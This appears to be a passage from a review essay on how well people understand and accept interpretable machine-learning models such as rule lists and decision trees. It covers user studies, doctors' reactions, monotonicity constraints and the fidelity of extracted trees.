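Fürnkranz and colleagues also considered the recognition heuristic, the tendency to favour whatever is familiar. For example, many people in the West think Hong Kong is larger than Chongqing because they have heard of Hong Kong, although Chongqing has about four times as many inhabitants. The heuristic could make longer rules seem more plausible, because they are more likely to contain something familiar. The researchers estimated familiarity from how central each condition's page is in Wikipedia's network of links, and found no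 clear relationship with plausibility. Wikipedia links may be a poor measure of familiarity, so the heuristic may still have an effect.

### Feeling of understanding and test scores

Ratings might be able to replace comprehension tests for comparing models. Average ratings in the animal survey followed leaf count closely, and participants in the experiment by Huysmans and colleagues were most confident with the tables that they also read most accurately. These results don't show whether a person who feels that she understands a model actually does.

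van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, tested this with an imaginary system that advises people with diabetes to take more or less insulin than usual. The researchers wrote its rules by hand. For example, it advised a lower dose before more than 17 minutes of exercise and a higher dose after less than six hours of sleep. The 45 participants did not have diabetes and imagined that they did.

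Each participant first saw 18 situations with the system's advice. One group also saw a rule giving the boundary between the two kinds of advice, a second saw two similar past cases that had received different advice, and a third saw no explanation. Everyone then predicted the advice for 30 new situations and chose which of three factors had decided it. Finally, they rated their own understanding of the system.

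People who saw rules picked the deciding factor significantly more often than the other groups, and they rated their understanding significantly higher than people who saw no explanation did. But they were not significantly better at predicting the advice. Someone who looked only at the ratings would have wrongly concluded that rules helped people predict it.

The ratings were even less informative about individuals. Their correlation with prediction scores was −0.007, and their correlation with scores for the deciding factor was a non-significant 0.19. With so few participants, the true correlation with prediction scores could be anywhere between about −0.3 and 0.3, so a weak relationship is possible but a strong one is unlikely.

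Part of the reason may be that each participant rated only one system. If one person gives a 6 and another a 4, the first may understand more or may just rate more generously. In the animal survey, the same people rated all 11 trees, so generous and harsh raters affected every tree equally. Ratings are therefore more useful for comparing several models within one group of people than for finding out which people understood a particular model.

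The experiment was also harder than reading a printed tree, because participants saw one rule at a time, had to remember it, and never saw the complete set. Several said they had trouble applying what they had learned to new situations. But people with no explanation already identified the deciding factor almost 70% of the time, compared with 33% by guessing, so common sense about sleep and exercise left less for the explanations to add.

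### Explanations that persuade

In a second experiment, another 45 people decided on the insulin dose themselves after seeing the system's advice, which was wrong a third of the time. In a practice round, they learned after each decision whether they had been right. A good explanation should help people follow correct advice and reject wrong advice.

Explanations made people follow the advice more often, but neither rules nor examples significantly improved their decisions. This suggests that an explanation can increase people's trust in a system without helping them see when it is wrong.

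The evidence is weaker for rules than for examples. One participant in the rule group followed the advice only a third of the time, and van der Waa and colleagues report that leaving this person out affected the results. Even without that person, the p-value for rules was 0.049, just under the usual 0.05 threshold, compared with less than 0.001 for examples.

Participants also rated how well they could tell when the advice was correct. These ratings did not correlate significantly with the number of correct decisions they made (0.15). On average they thought the system was right 75% of the time, but it was actually right 67% of the time.

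### Reading more into a model than it contains

People can understand everything in an explanation and still draw conclusions it doesn't support. Xuan, Small and colleagues tested this in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* with 200 people in Britain, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. About half saw explanations of a decision tree, and the rest saw explanations of a logistic regression. Both models predicted disease risk and were trained directly on data rather than copied from a neural network.

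There were four kinds of explanation:

- the model itself, as a drawn tree or an equation with a table of its weights
- a bar chart of how important each input was to the model overall
- a chart of how the prediction for one person changed with two of the inputs
- a sentence about what would have had to be different for that person to get another prediction

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation contained enough information to judge one statement true or false, but not the other.

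When the explanation settled whether a statement was true, people answered correctly 85% of the time with the two-input chart, 68% with the bar chart, 53% with the sentence and 50% with the model itself. Guessing between "true" and "false" would also give 50%. The 50% for the model combines trees with equations, so it isn't a score for trees alone. But it is a reason not to assume that members of the public will read a model as well as the computing students and researchers in the animal survey did.

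People did much worse on the other statements. "Impossible to infer" was the right answer to four of the eight questions, but participants chose it less than twice on average. After seeing the two-input chart, for instance, many concluded that those two inputs were the most important, although the researchers had picked them at random from the inputs the model used.

Participants made a similar mistake with trees by assuming that the top condition was the most important. Trees A and B from the running example are the same model with different conditions at the top, so readers who judged importance by position could disagree about which condition matters most.

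People's confidence did not reliably indicate whether they had understood. When the explanation gave enough information to judge a statement, people who answered correctly were more confident than people who didn't. But when it gave too little, those who wrongly drew a conclusion were more confident than those who recognised that they couldn't, and this difference was significant for the bar chart and the model itself. Psychologists call the general tendency the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people feel they understand how something works in much more detail than they do.

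Xuan and colleagues also found that participants rated the two charts as easier to understand than the model or the sentence, but drew more unsupported conclusions from them. They infer that easy explanations are more misleading. They may well be right, but they compared only four kinds of explanation, and each had its own statements. Perhaps the statements about the charts were more tempting. The result is still a good reason to include some questions that can't be answered from the model in comprehension tests, since a test without them would miss this kind of error.

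### Raw rules against charts and lists

Ratings are still sometimes the only evidence that people find an explanation interpretable. Umbrico, Coraci and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Interpretability of Rule-Based Explanations Through Information Retrieval*, worked with 301 rules extracted from a group of neural networks. The rules predict a patient's risk of arm lymphedema, a swelling that can follow breast cancer treatment. Several rules usually apply to a patient, and each consists of numerical conditions.

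Thirty people, some of them AI experts, saw predictions for four realistic patients presented as raw rules, a radar chart and a list with percentages. The chart and the list showed how much each factor, such as body mass index, contributed to the prediction. Participants rated each form from 1 to 5 for interpretability and usefulness. They rated the raw rules significantly lower on both measures and rated the chart and the list about equally. AI experts' ratings did not differ significantly from other people's.

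This is decent evidence that people would rather look at a chart or a list than at a set of numerical rules. That matters to a hospital, because staff may ignore a display they dislike. But it doesn't show that people understand the model better, since nobody had to answer a question about it. The forms also contain different information. A list can show that body mass index has a weight of 85%, but a reader needs the rules to find the value at which the prediction would change.

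Nor can the ratings tell us whether the percentages are right, and there is some reason to doubt them. Umbrico and colleagues adapted a formula that search engines use to find words that are distinctive of a document. They reversed it, so that a factor that appears in many of a patient's rules should count as more relevant. Suppose seven rules apply to a patient, all with the same length and coverage, and a factor appears once in each of k of them. The published formula then ranks factors by k × log(7/k), with lower values meaning more relevant:

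| Rules that contain the factor | k × log(7/k) | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.95 | 2 |
| 4 | 2.24 | 3 |
| 2 | 2.51 | 4 |

A factor that appears in all seven rules ranks first, as intended. But a factor in only one rule ranks as more relevant than a factor in four, because the value is low both for factors in every rule and for factors in very few. Participants could not have noticed this from a list of percentages, and they could reasonably have rated the list as highly interpretable even if its order was wrong. To find out whether the list helps, the researchers would need to ask people which changes would lower a patient's predicted risk and check the answers against the networks.

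## Reports from doctors and other specialists

Almost none of the participants in the studies so far would have had to act on the model they were reading. A doctor screening patients would have to act on it, and a scientist might have to defend it in print. The evidence from such specialists is mostly old and anecdotal, but it includes one small experiment with doctors.

### Two neurologists and 32 rule lists

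Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (1997), in *Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases*, wanted rules that doctors could use to spot early dementia. They had each patient's age, sex, years of education and answers to two standard tests. One test asks the patient to repeat a name and address, then recall them a few minutes later. Doctors normally add up the errors and compare the total with a cut-off. Models learned from the separate answers were more accurate than the cut-off, but some of the rules were very odd. A program called FOCL learned this list from 300 patient records (reworded slightly):

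1. If the patient has over 5 years of education, doesn't know the date and can't name a nearby street, predict normal.
2. Otherwise, if the patient needed more than 2 repetitions to learn the address and is over 86, predict normal.
3. Otherwise, if the patient has over 9 years of education and made fewer than 2 mistakes recalling the address, predict normal.
4. Otherwise, predict impaired.

Line 3 makes sense, but lines 1 and 2 treat wrong answers and old age as signs of health. Line 1 predicts "normal" for a 75-year-old woman with eight years of education who knows neither the date nor the street. If she knew the date, none of the first three lines would apply and the prediction would be "impaired". Pazzani and colleagues considered such rules unacceptable in practice because they contradict the purpose of the tests.

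To see whether doctors agreed, the researchers used FOCL to produce 16 lists in the ordinary way and 16 without any conditions that pointed the wrong way. They printed each list on its own sheet and shuffled the sheets. On a scale from 0 to 10, two neurologists then rated how willing they would be to follow each list when screening patients.

| | Neurologist 1 | Neurologist 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating, ordinary lists | 3.25 | 0.25 |
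| Average rating, lists without contradictory conditions | 5.56 | 2.38 |
| Correlation between rating and contradictory conditions | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| Correlation between rating and number of conditions | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Correlation between rating and number of rules | 0.28 | 0.01 |

(The paper gives the correlations without signs, but the averages show that contradictory conditions went with lower ratings.)

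With 32 lists, a correlation below about 0.35 could easily be due to chance, so only the contradictory conditions clearly mattered. This is good evidence for Freitas's complaint that counting parts ignores content. It is weaker evidence that length doesn't matter, because the researchers deliberately kept all the lists short, at between four and five conditions on average, and length can't predict much if it hardly varies. The same neurologists might well have refused to use a list of 50 sensible conditions.

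Neurologist 1 had worked on the project for about a year and knew that its aim was to produce comprehensible rules. Neurologist 2 had no connection with it and didn't know the aim, but raised the ratings by almost as much, which suggests that the increase wasn't just due to Neurologist 1's involvement. Still, an average of 2.38 out of 10 shows little willingness to use the lists.

One of the lists that FOCL learned without contradictory conditions suggests a possible reason. Its third line predicts "normal" for anyone with more than 17 years of education, whatever their test answers. A retired professor who couldn't recall any of the address would pass the screening. The condition is right to treat more education as a sign of lower risk, but the line is still absurd.

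Pazzani and colleagues say they studied comprehensibility, but both neurologists could presumably follow all 32 lists. The neurologists' ratings measured acceptance, which is much closer to plausibility.

### Trees that left out too much

Some specialists have asked for larger models. Lavrac (1999), in *Selected techniques for data mining in medicine*, reports that physicians often disliked small trees because they described patients in too little detail to support a reliable decision. In the main example, a program learned to diagnose rheumatic diseases and pruned its trees, removing branches the data didn't reliably support. A specialist who reviewed the trees found many of them "unnatural" and complained that they didn't give enough information, although they were significantly more accurate than medical experts.

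The researchers explained why the trees were so small and encouraged the specialist to put back some of the missing parts. This made the trees less accurate, but the specialist preferred them. Lavrac took the story from Bratko's *Machine Learning*, which concludes that researchers should judge models by interpretability as well as accuracy.

The specialist's complaint is understandable because a tree needs only enough conditions to tell one diagnosis from another. It can therefore omit a symptom that any doctor would mention when describing the disease. In the same field, a rule-learning program produced a rule that diagnoses one kind of joint inflammation in men over 46 with psoriasis and more than three painful joints. The rule uses only four of the 16 facts recorded for each patient. Doctors who are used to asking about all 16 may reasonably wonder why the rule leaves out the other 12.

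Lavrac and other researchers tried to make the rules look more natural by giving the program some of the specialist's own knowledge, such as which kinds of joint pain typically occur with long morning stiffness. The specialist was only slightly more satisfied. Physicians were happier with a method called naive Bayes, which uses every recorded fact. It scores each fact v as evidence for a diagnosis c:

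score = log₂ P(c | v) − log₂ P(c)

Here P(c) is the share of all patients who have diagnosis c, and P(c | v) is the share among patients with fact v. If 20% of all patients have a disease, but 40% of those with long morning stiffness do, the stiffness counts as one point in favour. A fact that lowers the share to 10% counts as one point against. The doctor sees all the points for and against. Doctors told the researchers that this was close to how they diagnosed patients.

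This suggests that the physicians wanted to see all the evidence, and that a larger tree was just the closest a tree-growing program could get to that. It doesn't show that they understood larger trees better, since nobody tested how well they understood trees of either size. The detailed account also covers only one specialist, who knew which trees were the originals and had helped to change them.

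Freitas also mentions a tree that diagnoses patients by testing only for fever, which doctors would not accept. The example comes from Elomaa's *In Defense of C4.5* (1994), a reply to a finding that one-test rules are nearly as accurate as full trees on common data sets. The claim about doctors is probably true, but it is best read as an illustration, because Elomaa compared accuracy, not doctors' reactions.

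### Too many rules to read

Other specialists have found models too large. In one of Freitas's cases, 41 rules overwhelmed a scientist. The original report, Schwabacher and Langley's *Discovering Communicable Scientific Knowledge from Spatio-Temporal Data*, describes a team of Earth scientists who wanted to use climate to predict how green each part of the world is. *Discovering Communicable Models from Earth Science Data* (Schwabacher, Langley and colleagues, 2007) lists three Earth scientists on the project.

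The scientists had already published a model with two parts, one for warm places and one for cool ones. A commercial program called Cubist produced a more accurate model, but it had 41 rules. The scientists had difficulty interpreting them, and some of the rules clearly made no sense. The researchers then made Cubist produce fewer rules by raising the share of the data that each rule had to cover:

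| Rules | Correlation between predicted and actual greenness |
|---|---|
| 41 | 0.91 |
| 12 | 0.90 |
| 7 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.84 |

Going from 41 rules to 12 made the model almost no worse, so there was little reason to make anyone read the longer version. We can't conclude from this case that 41 ordinary if-then rules are too many, though, because each of Cubist's rules contains an equation. In the two-rule model, one equation has five terms and the other has four, so 41 rules of similar length would contain nearly 200 coefficients. The nonsensical rules must also have made the model harder to interpret.

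The way the rules were displayed also mattered. When the researchers coloured a world map to show where each rule of a six-rule model applied, the scientists found it very interesting because they could recognise major features of the Earth's landscape and climate. Unlike a list of equations, the map helped them connect the rules with something they already knew.

Freitas's most extreme case is a user who went through 29,050 rules and found 220 of interest, fewer than one in a hundred. At a minute per rule, this would take 12 working weeks. But the user may have understood all the others and found them obvious or useless. The case is a good reason to filter rules before showing them to people, but it is almost no evidence about whether people can understand a long rule set.

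*Discovering Conforming and Unexpected Classification Rules*, by Liu, Hsu and Chen, discusses filters that compare rules with beliefs the user has entered. If a doctor believes that a positive blood test means disease, a rule that predicts no disease after a positive test has an unexpected conclusion. Liu and colleagues treat such rules as potentially interesting, whereas Pazzani and colleagues tried to prevent them.

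### Making models agree with experts

Pazzani and colleagues prevented them with monotonicity constraints, which require that raising an input can only push the prediction in one direction. For dementia, the researchers specified that the risk of impairment rises with age and with each wrong answer, and falls with education.

FOCL builds a rule by adding one condition at a time, each time choosing the one that best separates normal patients from impaired ones. With the constraints, it first discards every condition that violates them. When building a rule to identify normal patients, for example, it can use "fewer than 2 mistakes" but not "more than 2 mistakes".

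The constraints barely affected accuracy, which was 90.7% with them and 90.6% without. Pazzani and colleagues give two reasons why the program had been choosing contradictory conditions. By the time it adds the last condition to a rule, it has few patients left to learn from, so a coincidence can look like a pattern. Several conditions may also be about equally useful, and the program takes whichever scores highest, even if it looks strange to a doctor.

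Anyone choosing between models by accuracy alone could easily end up with one that no neurologist would use. When the researchers reversed all the constraints, so that old age and wrong answers could only count as signs of health, accuracy fell significantly but was still 88.1%.

A strict constraint rules out a contradictory condition however much evidence supports it. Pazzani and colleagues planned to soften this by allowing such a condition when no acceptable one was informative enough. *ESC-Rules*, by Glauer, West and colleagues, describes a method that trains rules for accuracy but penalises them for breaking constraints the user has specified.

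*Learning Cognitive-Test-Based Interpretable Rules for Prediction and Early Diagnosis of Dementia* describes a system in which doctors select the cognitive tests, a neural network designed to produce rules is trained on the results, and doctors pick the final rules after seeing how well they perform. Letting doctors choose should avoid rules like the one about the date and the street. But the doctors who choose the rules will find them acceptable, so a fair test of acceptance would need different doctors.

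Researchers can also measure how well a finished model agrees with expert knowledge. In *Performance of Classification Models from a User Perspective*, Martens, Vanthienen and colleagues (2011) propose judging models on accuracy, comprehensibility and justifiability, and introduce a metric for justifiability. They applied it to credit scoring and to predicting which customers will leave a company.

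A much simpler measure, which is not their metric, follows from Pazzani and colleagues' counts:

contradiction share = contradictory conditions / all conditions

Four of the seven conditions in the odd dementia list (57%) point in the wrong direction: not knowing the date, not knowing the street, needing more repetitions and being over 86. FOCL's ordinary lists averaged 2.13 such contradictory conditions out of 4.65, or 46%.

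A program can calculate this share once an expert has specified the directions, but the measure has weaknesses. The line that passes every retired professor scores zero, the best possible score, and a contradictory condition counts the same whether it affects one patient in a thousand or half of them. The expert can also be wrong about the directions.

### When the strange rule is correct

The rheumatology specialist preferred less accurate trees. Choosing a model based on that specialist's approval might have led to worse diagnoses for patients. Experts' judgment is valuable when they notice a mistake in a model, but they may also approve of a model because it repeats their own mistakes, and we can't tell from a rating which has happened.

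For a model learned directly from data, there is a good argument for preferring the version that experts believe. If two models are equally accurate, as in the dementia study, the doctor loses nothing by using the sensible one. This argument doesn't apply to a model extracted from a network, because a good copy should reproduce the network's behavior even where that behavior is foolish.

Suppose a network makes the same predictions as tree A from the running example, except that it predicts no disease for everyone over 80. Of 100 patients, eight are over 80, and tree A predicts disease for four of them, so its fidelity is 96%. A doctor would probably find tree A reasonable. Adding a condition that predicts no disease for anyone over 80 would raise the fidelity to 100%, but the doctor would object, and a monotonicity constraint on age would prevent an extraction program from producing that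 tree. The hospital would then get the more believable tree and a network that misses disease in its oldest patients. The high fidelity score would make it easy to overlook that tree A differs from the network on half of the patients over 80.

Applying the constraint while the network is being trained can remove the fault, and an ordinary extraction program can then produce a tree that is both sensible and faithful. If the constraint is applied only during extraction, the network still has the fault, but the reader can't see it in the tree.

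The Earth scientists' project shows a better use of expert knowledge. The researchers trained a model on each year's data and tested it on the next year's. Most of these tests gave correlations of at least 0.90, but when the model trained on 1984 data was tested on 1985 data, the correlation was only 0.80. The researchers first suspected El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific that affects weather around the world. But a graph showed that the predictions had all shifted in the same way, and the scientists thought the shift was too sudden to have a natural cause. The actual cause was that the 1983 and 1984 data lacked a correction for changes in the satellite's measurements. With the corrected data, the correlation rose to 0.91.

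The scientists' knowledge was useful here because they investigated the surprising result. Doctors could do the same with a strange rule in an extracted tree, and they have an advantage over Pazzani and colleagues' neurologists because they can test the network directly. To check the rule about patients over 80, someone could take the records of real patients in their seventies, change only the age to 81, and run both versions through the network. If the predictions rarely change from disease to no disease, the extraction program probably made a mistake. If they often do, the tree is right about the network, and the doctor has a good reason not to use the network.
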